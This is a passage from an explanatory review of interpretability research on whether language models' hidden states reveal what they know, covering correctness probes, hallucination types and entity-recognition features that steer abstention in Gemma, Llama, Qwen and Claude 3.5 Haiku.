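- surface features, such as the question's length, its capital letters and digits, and any year it mentions;
- the surface features plus the domain;
- the surface features, the domain and the category (well-known, obscure or later), which amounts to a human estimate of difficulty.

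Each classifier gets the same labels and the same training and test splits as the probe. Kazei measures the hidden state's contribution as the probe's accuracy minus that of the best of these four baselines. These are the results for Qwen3-1.7B:

| Prediction | Majority class | Best question-only baseline | Probe | Gain over baseline (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct or not, all 784 questions | 70.0% | 80.0% | 82.4% | +2.4 |
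| Correct or not, 296 older facts | 52.7% | 81.8% | 84.8% | +3.0 |
| Correct or not, 153 obscure facts | 66.7% | 83.0% | 80.5% | −2.5 |
| Refusal or wrong answer, 549 failures | 73.2% | 82.0% | 89.4% | +7.4 |

The majority-class column gives the accuracy of always predicting the more common outcome. The probe beats this baseline by 32 points on the older facts, but the baseline is too weak because a classifier can beat it without any information about the model's memory. Qwen3-1.7B answered 54 of the 70 older history questions correctly and 42 of the 68 on culture, but only 25 of the 87 on science and 19 of the 71 on cinema. A rule that uses only the domain, predicting success for history and culture and failure for science and cinema, is right on 210 of the 296 questions (71%), which is 18 points above the majority-class baseline.

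The probe predicts correctness at most 3 points better than the question-only baselines, and on obscure facts it does worse than the best baseline. These differences are within the variation between test folds. The comparison also slightly favours the probe, because its score comes from the best of 29 layers. When Kazei shuffled the labels, picking the best layer was enough to produce an average gain of 0.6 points.

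The probe was better at predicting whether a failure would be a refusal or a wrong answer than at predicting whether an answer would be correct. Its gain was 7.4 points on Qwen3-1.7B and 16.3 on Gemma 2 2B, but only 2.2 on Llama 3.2 3B, which is again within the variation between folds. Kazei offers a plausible explanation for the difference. The model produces the refusal, so its late hidden states must encode a refusal that is about to begin. Correctness also depends on facts outside the model, and the network need not represent it.

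### A stronger signal in Llama

The best evidence against the wording objection comes from the same preprint. Kazei repeated the test on samples from PopQA and TriviaQA, this time drawing 30 subsamples with equal numbers of correct and incorrect responses, so that always guessing one outcome would be right 50% of the time. The table shows the average gain over the best question-only baseline, in percentage points, and the range across the subsamples.

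| Model | Questions | Gain | Range | Gain without refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | PopQA | +4.4 | 2.1 to 6.5 | +3.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | PopQA | +5.8 | 2.3 to 11.6 | not tested |
| Llama 3.2 3B | PopQA | +24.9 | 20.6 to 29.0 | +20.8 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | TriviaQA | +9.6 | 5.1 to 13.8 | +9.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | TriviaQA | +21.3 | 19.5 to 22.9 | +17.7 |

Llama refused 63% of the PopQA questions, and a refusal counts as "not correct", so its probe might only have been detecting refusals. When Kazei removed the refusals and retrained the probe, about five sixths of the gain remained (last column). Model size doesn't explain the difference between the families either, because Qwen3-4B is larger than Llama 3.2 3B but gained much less. Kazei suspects a difference in chat tuning, but the families differ in too many other ways for his experiments to test this.

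The size of Llama's gain also depends on how good the question-only baselines are. On the balanced TriviaQA questions without refusals, the best baseline reached only 56.5%, barely above guessing. These baselines used simple text features and a few hundred training questions. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues used a strong text encoder and far more questions to train their text classifier, which slightly outperformed their probes on TriviaQA. Kazei acknowledges that his baselines probably understate what the text reveals. A better baseline might therefore reduce Llama's 21-point gain considerably, but it would have to be much more accurate to eliminate it.

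Kazei also trained a correctness probe on each of the three question sets and tested it on the other two without refitting. He compared the results with a majority-class baseline.

| Model | Average margin, same set | Average margin, other sets |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | +18.9 | +15.2 |
| Gemma 2 2B | +13.1 | −7.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | +8.7 | −1.2 |

The Llama probe keeps about 81% of its margin when tested on a different dataset. Gemma's probe worked well on data similar to its training set, but after training on ConfabQA it classified only 38% of PopQA responses correctly. Always predicting failure would have scored 80%.

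The 81% is weaker evidence than the gains on PopQA and TriviaQA because its baseline is the majority class. Refusals may also account for part of the 81%. The Llama probes from the other two sets reached about 94% on ConfabQA, where Llama answered 240 questions correctly and refused at least 475. A classifier that detected only upcoming refusals would be right on both groups, which make up 91% of the set.

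The wording objection holds for correctness in Qwen3-1.7B on ConfabQA, where the hidden state adds almost nothing, but it explains the results for Llama 3.2 3B less easily. The same code can therefore support either conclusion, depending on which model is tested. All the models in the preprint have 4 billion parameters or fewer, and Qwen3-1.7B graded every answer, including Llama's. A stricter grader with web search gave the same grade as Qwen3-1.7B on 87% of Qwen's ConfabQA answers.

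### Recall without truth

Even a probe that uses information from the model itself may not be detecting truth. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* that hidden states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling stored information, and that recall can produce a false answer as easily as a true one.

They tested two base models, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B-v0.3, on 12,293 unfinished statements about people, such as "The name of the father of [person] is". The statements asked for a father, mother, spouse or date of birth. A correct completion counts as a *factual association*. The researchers divided the wrong completions into two groups:

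- An *associated hallucination* depends on something the model learned about the person, even though the result is false.
- An *unassociated hallucination* has little to do with the person. The model produces a name or date that would fit almost anyone.

To sort the errors, they blocked attention from the tokens of the person's name, so that later tokens could no longer draw on it, and measured how much the model's prediction changed. Their measure was the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the prediction with the name (P) and without it (Q):

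JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M)

Here M is the average of P and Q, and KL(P‖M) is the sum of P·log(P/M) over all possible next tokens. With logarithms to base 2, the divergence is 0 if the two predictions are identical and 1 if no token has a nonzero probability in both. A wrong answer counted as associated if its divergence was above the average for correct answers, and as unassociated otherwise. For Llama-3-8B this gave 3,506 factual associations, 1,406 associated hallucinations and 7,381 unassociated hallucinations.

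### Barack Obama and Chicago

Cheang and colleagues illustrate an associated hallucination with the statement "Barack Obama was born in the city of Chicago." He was born in Honolulu, but his name and Chicago appear together very often in the training text. They did not test birthplace relations, and the probabilities below are invented to show how the sorting works.

Suppose that after "Barack Obama was born in the city of" a model puts 70% on Chicago, 20% on Honolulu and 10% on everything else. With the name blocked, the model can use only the rest of the sentence, and it puts 3% on Chicago, 1% on Honolulu and 96% on everything else. Counting "everything else" as one outcome, the divergence between the two distributions is 0.64. The model's top answer, Chicago, is wrong even though it depends heavily on the name.

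The model has learned nothing about a person named Brenda Johnston. It completes "Brenda Johnston was born in the city of" with Portland, which it gives a probability of 6%. With the name blocked, Portland still gets 4%, and the divergence is about 0.002. Any threshold between this divergence and the one for Chicago classifies Chicago as an associated hallucination and Portland as an unassociated one.

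The model produces the Chicago error through the same steps as a correct answer. In the account of factual recall that Cheang and colleagues adopt, early layers add stored attributes to the hidden state of the name, attention in the middle layers copies them to the last token, and the upper layers select the one to output. If the prompt were "Barack Obama taught law in the city of", these steps would produce "Chicago", which would be correct. (The paper uses "studied" as its correct example, but Obama taught in Chicago and studied elsewhere.) A probe that measures how strongly information about Obama reaches the last token would therefore give similar readings for the error and the correct answer.

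### What the interventions and detectors found

Cheang and colleagues tested whether real errors follow this pattern by intervening at every layer in three ways. They corrupted the hidden states of the name, cut attention from the name to the last token, and corrupted the hidden state of the last token. The interventions that affected correct answers also affected associated hallucinations, at similar layers. All three had much weaker effects on unassociated hallucinations.

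The hidden states showed the same division. By layer 25 of Llama-3-8B, last-token states for correct answers had an average cosine similarity to one another of about 0.2, so they pointed in quite different directions for different people. The average was about the same for associated hallucinations. Unassociated hallucinations stayed more alike, at about 0.5, because little information about the individual had reached the last token. In a two-dimensional plot, they formed their own cluster, while associated hallucinations overlapped with correct answers.

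The researchers then trained separate detectors for the two kinds of error, each on 1,000 correct answers and 1,000 hallucinations. The table gives AUROCs for Llama-3-8B.

| Signal | Associated hallucinations | Unassociated hallucinations |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden state at the name | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Attention from last token to name | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Hidden state at the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
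| Wikipedia page views of the person | 0.48 | 0.87 |
| Agreement among five sampled answers | 0.62 | 0.84 |

In Mistral, the last-token probe scored 0.63 on associated hallucinations and 0.92 on unassociated ones.

Page views are not derived from the model's hidden states, yet they detect unassociated hallucinations (the right-hand column) almost as well as the best probe does. Among the least popular people, 94% of Llama's answers were unassociated hallucinations. A probe could therefore score highly in that column by detecting obscure names, which brings back the objection that it picks up only features of the question.

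Fine-tuning produced the same split. Cheang and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B to refuse 1,000 questions that had led to unassociated hallucinations and to keep answering 1,000 others that it had answered correctly. On new questions, it refused 82% of those that had produced unassociated hallucinations and 28% of those that had produced associated ones. It also refused 29.5% of those it had previously answered correctly, so the training had not taught it to separate associated hallucinations from facts. Training directly on associated hallucinations raised the refusal rate on them to only 33%.

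Part of the overlap comes from the sorting method, because Cheang and colleagues classed a hallucination as associated only if it depended on the name more than the average correct answer does. A signal that measures only this dependence was therefore bound to confuse the two groups, and they accept that the attention results partly follow from their labels. The last-token probe is better evidence because they trained it specifically to separate associated hallucinations from correct answers. It could have used any difference between them, but it reached only 0.69.

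Detecting recall is still useful. Only 16% of Llama's errors were associated hallucinations, so if the aim is to make a model abstain about people it has never learned about, a detector of missing recall covers most of the failures. It would do less well on the questions people are likely to ask most often. For the most popular group, 14% of all answers were associated hallucinations and 34% were unassociated, so associated hallucinations, which are harder to detect, made up nearly a third of the errors.

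There is also some evidence that hidden states can distinguish a false association from the truth once the model has a specific answer to process. In the Volvo B58 example from Gekhman and colleagues, the wrong answer, BMW, seemed to come from an association with BMW's B58 engine, yet the internal score favoured the correct answers. This is one question in a different model, but it suggests that a model may have the information to reject a false association even when the association can't be detected before the answer.

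### More realistic statements

The third objection concerns how well probes generalise. *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues, 2025) re-examined an influential 2023 experiment by Azaria and Mitchell, in which a small neural network learned to classify statements as true or false from the hidden state at their last token. The statements covered six topics, including cities, animals and chemical elements. The network was trained on five topics and tested on the sixth. Unlike the probes that used only questions, it classified complete statements.

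Servedio and colleagues reproduced the result. The best layer gave an average accuracy of 0.83 with Llama 2 7B and 0.71 with OPT-6.7B. But the original authors had made the false statements by inserting random values, and many were absurd, so Servedio and colleagues tried two kinds of more realistic test.

They first replaced the random falsehoods with plausible ones. For each fact, they inserted every available value into the sentence and computed the model's perplexity, which is lower when the model assigns the text a higher probability. They kept a fact only if its true version ranked among the most probable tenth of the alternatives, a sign that the model might have learned it. They then drew a false version from alternatives that were about as probable as the true one or more probable. For example, "Tantalum has the symbol Cs" became "Tantalum has the symbol Tm".

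For the other test, the researchers used the models' own answers. They asked each model the same TriviaQA questions ten times, had OpenAI's GPT-4o mini grade the answers, and kept the questions with about as many right answers as wrong ones. This produced about 5,000 statements for Llama 2 7B. They trained and tested new probes on these statements, holding out one quiz website at a time.

| Test statements | Llama 2 7B | OPT-6.7B |
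|---|---|---|
| Original, with random falsehoods | 0.83 | 0.71 |
| Plausible falsehoods, probe trained on the original set | 0.74 | 0.65 |
| Plausible falsehoods, probe trained on similar ones | 0.77 | 0.64 |
| The model's own answers to TriviaQA | 0.59 | 0.58 |

The figures are average accuracies at the best layer, and guessing would give about 0.5. Accuracy was lower on plausible falsehoods but still clearly above guessing. Most of the signal disappeared on the models' own answers. Accuracy was between 0.48 and 0.54 on answers to TruthfulQA questions, and at most 0.56 on answers to SQuAD 2.0, a set of questions on Wikipedia passages.

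Rewording a statement could change whether the probe judged it true. The probe gave the true statement "Roquefort cheese is made from sheep's milk" a score of 0.79. When the statement was reworded as "The milk of sheep is used to make 'Roquefort Cheese'", the score fell to 0.49 and the probe classified it as false. The false version of the original sentence, with cow's milk, scored 0.85, higher than either true version.

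*LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) found that hidden states separated true statements from false ones less reliably when the statements looked less like pre-training text. A topic's coverage in the pre-training data did not explain how robust this separation was, so more data on a topic may not make it more robust. In *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* (2024), a probe trained on TruthfulQA beat the model's own evaluation of its answers by nearly 20 points on held-out TruthfulQA questions, but fell about 10 points behind it on eight other datasets.

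Servedio and colleagues tested an unusually hard case. Each question they kept has about as many right answers as wrong ones, so a probe can't use the question's subject or difficulty to predict which answers are right. This makes the test a strong control for wording, but it also removes the questions that a model reliably answers or reliably fails. A probe that recognised these half-known questions perfectly would rate each at about 50%, so it couldn't pick out the right answers. The low scores therefore count against a general truth detector, but they are much weaker evidence about whether hidden states separate known questions from unknown ones.

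Some probes generalise on that narrower task. The direction that Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues found with trivia questions worked on several other kinds of factual question. Servedio and colleagues also used only two older models, and a larger model might do better.

### What would count as evidence of self-knowledge

A high accuracy or AUROC is not enough. A convincing probe result would need to include the following:

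1. *A strong question-only baseline.* It should have the same labels and training questions as the probe, a good text encoder, and outside information such as the subject's popularity. Seo and colleagues estimate the model-side contribution by subtracting the question-side score from the full score. The subtraction is only approximate. Models tend to know more about famous people, so fame and knowledge overlap, and the method credits the overlap to the question. A small remainder doesn't prove that the model lacks self-knowledge.

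2. *A comparison with another model.* *Looking Inward* (2024) sets a strict standard for introspection: a model has introspective access to a fact about itself only if a stronger model, given the first model's training data and the same query, does not report that fact. An equivalent test for probes is whether one model's hidden states predict its successes better than another model's hidden states do. In the closest test so far, by Kadavath and colleagues, only one of the two models had such an advantage, and it was small.

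3. *Separate scores for different failures.* Refusals, associated hallucinations and unassociated hallucinations need their own figures, because a pooled score can hide a weakness. Suppose one probe had an AUROC of 0.93 on unassociated hallucinations and 0.69 on associated ones. With errors in the proportions that Cheang and colleagues found, its overall AUROC would be 0.84 × 0.93 + 0.16 × 0.69, or about 0.89.

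4. *New subjects and new phrasings.* Researchers should test the probe on both without refitting it, and transfer the question-only baseline in the same way. Otherwise a cue that two question sets share could pass for a general signal.

5. *An intervention.* Only this can show that the model uses the signal. When Kazei pushed Qwen3-1.7B's hidden states along its correctness direction, for instance, pushes towards "correct" and towards "incorrect" had much the same effect.

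## How does recognising a name switch off "I don't know"?

Kazei's attempt to steer a model by correctness gave no clear result. Interventions have worked better on a narrower signal, whether the model recognises the person, film or place that a question names. On the best-described account, some chat models decline factual questions by default, and recognising the name switches that default off. The account also explains one kind of hallucination, in which a model recognises a name and answers even though it lacks the particular fact.

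Most of the evidence comes from two studies. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found features for familiar and unfamiliar names in open models and used them to change how often the models abstain. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced the steps inside Claude 3.5 Haiku between reading a name and apologising for not knowing the answer. Claude 3.5 Haiku is a small production model Anthropic released in October 2024.

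### Features for familiar and unfamiliar names

Ferrando and colleagues took about 34,700 basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata, with several attributes of each, such as a player's birthplace or a song's album. They prompted the base versions of Gemma 2 2B and 9B to complete statements such as "The movie 12 Angry Men was directed by". An entity counted as *known* if the model got at least two attributes right and *unknown* if it got every one wrong. The researchers dropped the entities in between.

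These labels apply to the entity as a whole, not to any single fact about it. Films have six attributes (director, screenwriter, release date, genre, duration and cast), and a film can count as known even if the model gets four of them wrong. The researchers accept that some labels will be inaccurate, since a model can correctly guess an attribute of an entity it has never encountered.

They then examined the hidden state at the last token of the name, using public sparse autoencoders that cover every layer of the Gemma 2 models. At that token the model has processed "12 Angry Men" but not "was directed by", so a feature there can depend on the film but not on which fact about it the statement will involve.

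For each feature, the researchers counted how often it was active, meaning above zero, on each group of entities. The *separation score* for unknown entities is the difference between the two shares:

s_unknown = f_unknown − f_known

Here f_unknown is the share of unknown entities on which the feature is active, and f_known is the share of known entities on which it is active. The score for known entities, s_known, is f_known − f_unknown. A feature that is active on every unknown entity and no known ones has an s_unknown of 1.

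To find features that work for all four types of entity, the researchers scored each feature on each type separately and ranked it by its lowest score. For example, a feature that scores 0.9 on players, 0.8 on films, 0.7 on songs and 0.1 on cities would rank below one that scores 0.6, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.4, because its lowest score is 0.1 rather than 0.4. They also excluded features that fired on more than 2% of random tokens, since those would not be specific to names.

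In Gemma 2 2B, the best scores rose through the early layers, peaked around layer 9 and then levelled off. The features that worked across all four entity types were also concentrated in the middle layers. The best known-entity feature was at layer 13 and the best unknown-entity feature at layer 15. The known-entity feature is active on "Michael Jordan" and "Yellow Submarine", and the unknown-entity feature is active on the misspelling "Michael Joordan" and on "Turquoise Submarine".

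As a further check, the researchers used 283 song titles released after the models' training data ended.

| Share of titles that activate | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| the unknown-entity feature | 53% | 55% | 76% |
| the known-entity feature | 6% | 22% | 13.4% |

The pattern is in the expected direction in all three models, but in the two Gemma models the unknown-entity feature misses nearly half of the titles. It was also a fairly weak detector in a later test. *Does the Model Use the Feature?* (Che and Li, 2026) measured both Gemma 2 2B features on 800 entities that had not been used to select them. The known-entity feature had an AUROC of 0.874 and the unknown-entity feature 0.745.

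The features do more than register how predictable a string of tokens is. A model can guess the end of a famous title from its beginning, so Ferrando and colleagues tested predictability as a simpler explanation by comparing each feature's activity on ordinary web text with the probability the model had given to the token. The correlations were at most 0.067 in all three models. Tokens that activated the unknown-entity features did tend to be less predictable than average, but the features fire on too few tokens for predictability alone to account for them.

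### Turning the features up and removing them

The features came from base models, but they also changed the behaviour of the chat versions. Ferrando and colleagues turned their statements into questions and asked the Gemma 2 2B chat model 100 questions about unknown entities. They counted a reply as an abstention if it contained one of a set of stock phrases, such as a statement that the model lacks access to real-time information. The unmodified model abstained on some of the questions.

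Raising the unknown-entity feature brought abstention close to 100% for all four types of entity. It could also make the model decline a question about a well-known basketball player. Raising the known-entity feature lowered abstention only slightly, although in one example it led the model to make up an answer about Wilson Brown, a nonexistent player it had previously declined to answer about.

The researchers also removed the unknown-entity direction from the network altogether. They changed every weight matrix that writes to the residual stream, subtracting the part that writes along this direction:

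W_new = W − W dᵀd

In this formula W is the matrix, d is the direction as a row vector of length 1, and dᵀ is the same vector as a column. No component can then write along d at any layer or token. Abstention fell sharply, which is strong evidence that the chat model needs something along this direction to abstain. Because the edit reaches every layer and token, it can't show where the direction matters.

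The steering was very strong. The researchers added a vector about twice as long as the hidden state at the last token of the name and at the tokens that close the user's turn. If the added vector is at right angles to the original state, the new state is more than twice as long as the original and points 63 degrees away from it. Ordinary text may never produce such a state.

Replies at different strengths show how such a large change can disturb a model. Unmodified, Gemma 2 2B gave Berlin as the birthplace of Leo Barnhorst, a player it has no information about. At a strength of 200 it replied that it had no access to such information, and at 400 that it couldn't find him. At 500, within the 400 to 550 range used in the experiments, it described him as a soccer player. At 700 its reply requested the correct spelling, and at 1,200 the reply began with a stray word fragment.

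The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. The unmodified Llama already abstained on a large share of questions about unknown entities, so the researchers also tested it on known ones. As in Gemma, steering with the unknown-entity feature raised abstention and removing that feature's direction lowered it, but raising the known-entity feature did not lower abstention.

### Less attention to an unfamiliar name

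The same features affect recall. Ferrando and colleagues first checked how Gemma 2 retrieves a fact. They copied hidden states from a prompt about a known entity into a prompt about an unknown one and measured how much the prediction changed. Early attention heads collect the parts of a name at its last token, and later heads carry attributes from there to the end of the prompt. For the basketball player Kawhi Leonard, one of these later heads, at layer 18, extracts "Clippers" and "Raptors", two of his teams, and another at layer 20 extracts "NBA" and "basketball".

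These heads attend more to known names than to unknown ones. Raising the unknown-entity feature reduced this attention even when the name was known, and raising the known-entity feature increased it. This experiment used a lower strength, 100 for the Gemma models. The researchers compared the average change across later heads with the change from ten random features.

| Model | Known-entity feature raises attention more | Unknown-entity feature lowers attention more |
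|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 10 of 10 comparisons | 9 of 10 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 10 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

In Gemma 2 9B, the second-ranked unknown-entity feature did much better than the top-ranked one, with a significant effect in nine of the ten comparisons.

This complicates the abstention results, because raising the unknown-entity feature could make a chat model decline in two ways. Later layers may treat the feature as a sign that the name is unfamiliar, or the feature may block retrieval of facts about the name, leaving the model with little to answer from. The experiments do not separate these two mechanisms, and both could operate at once.

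The features had a small effect on Gemma 2 2B's answers about its own knowledge. The researchers asked the model whether it was sure that it knew a given entity and compared the scores for "Yes" and "No". "Yes" tended to score higher, even for unknown entities. Raising the unknown-entity feature narrowed this gap for known entities, and raising the known-entity feature widened it for unknown ones.

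### A separate feature for uncertainty

Recognition can't identify errors about familiar names, so Ferrando and colleagues also looked for a feature that predicts mistakes. They worked with chat models, removed every question that a model declined to answer, and compared right answers with wrong ones. They read the hidden state at the last token before the reply, by which point the model has processed the whole question, including the relation.

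They ranked features by a t-statistic, which is the difference between a feature's average activation on right and wrong answers, divided by its standard error. As before, they favoured features that worked for every type of entity. The best feature in Gemma 2B IT, from the generation before Gemma 2, predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.732. In ordinary text it is active where information is missing, for example in a report that the cause of a fire "remains under investigation". The analysis left out basketball players because this model declined nearly all questions about them.

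The result comes from a different model than the one used in the main steering experiments, and the researchers did not report steering with this feature. The feature may therefore accompany errors without affecting whether the model abstains.

### The default in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Lindsey and colleagues started from individual replies and worked backwards. They trained a substitute for Haiku's feed-forward blocks, made up of 30 million features, only a few of which are active at a time. They then drew an *attribution graph* for each prompt, which shows how strongly each active feature promotes or suppresses other features and the next token. They named the features by reading texts that activate them, and grouped similar ones by hand.

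One question was which sport Michael Batkin plays, a name that means nothing to the model. Haiku apologised and said that it couldn't find a record of him. The graph for the first word of the apology shows two competing pathways:

1. Features that are active in nearly any conversation between a user and an assistant raise a group of "can't answer" features. In other contexts, these are active when the assistant disputes a question's premise or lacks the information to reply.
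2. The tokens of "Michael Batkin", together with a general feature for first names, activate "unfamiliar name" features. These raise the "can't answer" features further.
3. Meanwhile, the word "sport" activates features that favour naming a sport.
4. The "can't answer" features outweigh the sport features, so the reply begins with an apology.

The first step does not require evidence that the name is unfamiliar. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that the model declines by default in any conversation and answers only when something suppresses that default.

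When the question names Michael Jordan, features for Jordan activate a group of "known entity" and "known answer" features. These inhibit the "can't answer" features, which are weak or inactive here. The sport pathway then determines the reply, "Basketball". Nguyen and colleagues also measure similar competition in open models between components that promote answering and components that promote abstaining.

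Haiku seems to default to "I don't know" only in the assistant role. Given the plain text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", with no conversation format, it continued with "Pickleball". Nearly every sentence that begins this way goes on to name a sport, so a text predictor should name one too.

### A familiar name and a missing fact

The same circuit can fail when a name is familiar but the fact is not. Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known researcher in deep learning. It named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper in his field that he did not write. When they asked the same about Josh Batson, one of their co-authors, Haiku answered that it couldn't confidently name a paper.

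| | Josh Batson | Andrej Karpathy | Michael Jordan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | A paper he wrote | A paper he wrote | His sport |
| "Known answer" features | Inactive | Several weakly active | Active |
| Effect on "can't answer" features | None | Inhibited | Inhibited |
| Reply | Declines | Names the wrong paper | "Basketball" |

Invented numbers show why weak recognition can be enough to make the model answer. In this example, the conversation format adds 4 to "can't answer", an unfamiliar name adds 2, and the model declines if the total exceeds 3. Batson's name gives 4 + 2 = 6, so the model declines. Jordan's name subtracts 8, which gives 4 − 8 = −4, so the model answers. Karpathy's name subtracts only 3, but the total is 4 − 3 = 1, so the model still answers, whether or not it has stored the title of one of his papers.

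Once the default is off, the model produces the most plausible answer it can, and what it has learned about Karpathy makes a famous deep-learning paper plausible. This looks like what Cheang and colleagues call an associated hallucination. The account would also explain why their training rarely taught Llama-3-8B to decline questions that had led to such errors, since those questions contained something the model could recognise.

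Models often remember some facts about a named entity but not others, as Tamoyan and colleagues found with Gemma 2 2B. A switch that responds only to names would not distinguish the remembered facts from the forgotten ones. Haiku's "known answer" features may not make this distinction either, despite their label. People chose that label, and the features were active for Karpathy even though the model got the answer wrong.

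### What happened when Anthropic changed the features

An attribution graph describes the substitute network, so Lindsey and colleagues tested their account by changing features in Haiku itself.

- *Batkin.* Raising the "known answer" and "known entity" features made the model name an apparently random sport, in one case chess.
- *Jordan.* Inhibiting the "known answer" features sometimes produced words that suggest doubt, such as "Hypothetical".
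- *Batson.* Raising the "known answer" features suppressed the "unfamiliar name" and "can't answer" features, and the model made up a paper. The effect grew with the strength of the change.
- *Karpathy.* Inhibiting the "known answer" features substantially let the "can't answer" features rise, and the model eventually declined.

The Karpathy result is the most useful, because it starts from an error the model made without any steering and removes the supposed cause. But contrary to prediction, raising the "unfamiliar name" features on the Jordan question was not enough to make the model decline. Most of the changes also had to be large compared with the features' original activity, and the researchers infer that they have found only part of the mechanism.

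Haiku and Gemma 2 2B also differ in whether abstention is easier to turn on or off. In Gemma, the unknown-entity feature brought abstention near 100%, while the known-entity feature barely reduced it. In Haiku, the features for familiar names could turn abstention off, but those for unfamiliar names couldn't turn it on for Jordan. The comparison is loose because it sets 100 questions against a few prompts, and the two groups used different kinds of features. Still, we can't simply assume that Gemma has the default circuit described in Haiku.

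The Haiku results are case studies. Lindsey and colleagues write that their graphs gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that they chose to present successes. They call the examples existence proofs, which show that a mechanism operates in certain contexts but not how often. The work therefore doesn't show what share of Haiku's hallucinations come from a misfire of recognition. The graphs also hold the model's attention patterns fixed, so they leave out the kind of effect Ferrando and colleagues found, in which recognition changes how much an attention head attends to a name.

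### Ordinary strengths

Both studies used strong interventions, so they don't show whether the features have the same influence when they vary naturally. Che and Li tested this for the two published Gemma 2 2B features. They first repeated the original steering at a strength of 400, which again had a large effect, raising abstention on 400 questions about unknown entities from 33% to 79%.

They next set the unknown-entity feature to chosen values at only the last token of the name. Setting it to about the 95th percentile of its natural range changed abstention by only 1.5 percentage points (95% interval −1.2 to 4.2). Setting it to the far higher value reached in the published steering raised abstention by 12 points, compared with 46 points for the full steering, which also changed the tokens after the name.

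Che and Li then swapped values between matched questions, one about a known entity and one about an unknown entity of the same type. *Installation* copies the value from the unknown question into the known one, and *removal* copies it the other way. They express each effect as a fraction of the natural gap in abstention between the two groups. For installation:

ρ_install = (abstention after the copy − abstention before it) / natural gap

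The natural gap was 27.7 points across 148 pairs in Gemma and 44.75 points across 400 pairs in Llama 3.1 8B. The same test was run in both models on difference-in-means directions between known and unknown entities.

| What they swapped | Installation | Removal |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown-entity feature, Gemma 2 2B | 12% of gap | 7% of gap |
| Known-entity feature, Gemma 2 2B | 5% | 20% |
| Difference in means, Gemma 2 2B | 27% | 61% |
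| Difference in means, Llama 3.1 8B | 89% | 7% |

Installing the unknown-entity feature accounts for about 3 of Gemma's 27.7 points. None of the four effects for the published features was clearly different from zero. The published features therefore seem to account for little of the difference between known and unknown names, even though steering with one of them can almost always make the model abstain.

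The last two rows suggest that recognition matters at ordinary strengths, but a single feature captures little of it. In Llama, copying the unfamiliar value into a question about a known entity reproduces most of the gap. Copying the familiar value into a question about an unknown entity has little effect, perhaps because other parts of the network hold the same information. The pattern is reversed in Gemma, so even the broader direction works differently in the two models.

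The small removal effects are compatible with the sharp drop that Ferrando and colleagues found, because that team removed the direction from the whole network. Che and Li's results also show that the scope of an edit matters. Setting a direction for declining instructions to zero at one token reduced refusals by 5 points, while ablating it at every layer and token reduced them by 45. Installing that direction at a single token did raise refusals by 29 points, so a single-token edit can work when the direction carries enough of the signal.

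Another test compared common and rare names for the same thing. For example, Gemma answers more accurately about the game *Battlefield Play4Free* when the question uses its full name instead of "BFP4F". Across 500 such pairs, using the common name raised accuracy by 11.2 points and increased the known-entity feature's value. Copying the whole hidden state from the common name into the question with the rare one raised accuracy by 10.6 points, while copying only the feature's value lowered it by 0.2 points. The hidden state at the name's last token therefore contains something that helps the model recall the facts, but the known-entity feature doesn't supply it.

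Che and Li also cite two 2026 follow-ups that are consistent with this account. Galeone and colleagues found that the direction that detects made-up names can differ from the one that steers refusals. Vicentino ran a replication on a Qwen model and found that steering a single feature did not improve calibration and that ablating several increased hallucination.

### Polish names and models that never decline

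In other model families, the evidence that models recognise names is more consistent than the evidence that recognition switches off "I don't know". Brzezinka (2026) tested twelve chat models on Polish athletes, writers, musicians and cities in *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*. The dataset has 1,200 real entities, spread evenly over ten levels of Wikipedia traffic, and 240 invented ones with names of similar length. Brzezinka asked the models in Polish who or what each entity was.

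In the largest model of each of the four families, a probe on the last token of the question separated real from invented entities with an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.93. A classifier that used only the letters of the names reached 0.79, so spelling explains much of the signal but not all.

For real entities, the probe's score also rose with popularity, measured by traffic, in the models trained heavily on Polish. The rank correlation between score and traffic was 0.57 in Bielik-11B, a Polish model, compared with 0.09 in Google's Gemma-4-12B and 0.11 in Alibaba's Qwen3-14B. Further training on Polish text raised the correlation from 0.10 to 0.28 in one model and from 0.19 to 0.36 in another. Recognition is therefore partly a matter of degree, and it depends on the model's training data.

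Only Gemma-4-12B ever declined to answer. The largest Bielik, Qwen3 and PLLuM models (PLLuM is the other Polish-adapted family) each gave 1,600 answers, including 400 about invented entities, and never abstained. Bielik-11B answered correctly for 68% of the most popular entities but only 6% of the least popular. These models have a signal for familiarity, but it doesn't lead them to say "I don't know", so declining by default can't be a general property of chat models.

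Familiarity does not fully explain when Gemma-4-12B declines to answer. It declined in 44% of its answers about real entities and 62% of those about invented ones, but the type of entity made a larger difference. Among real entities, it declined between 52% and 64% of the time for people and 3% of the time for cities. Brzezinka interprets this as caution about biographies in addition to any signal for knowledge.

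Steering Gemma-4-12B along a familiarity direction completely changed its abstention. The direction was the difference in mean hidden states at layer 30 between well-known athletes and obscure or invented ones. The experiment used 42 athletes in each group.

| Athletes | No steering | Towards unfamiliar | Towards familiar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well known | 24% decline | 100% | 0% |
| Obscure but real | 81% | not reported | 0% |
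| Invented | 64% | not reported | 0% |

Steering the model towards familiarity made it write fluent biographies of people who do not exist. Steering it with random vectors of the same length never made it abstain and garbled the text instead.

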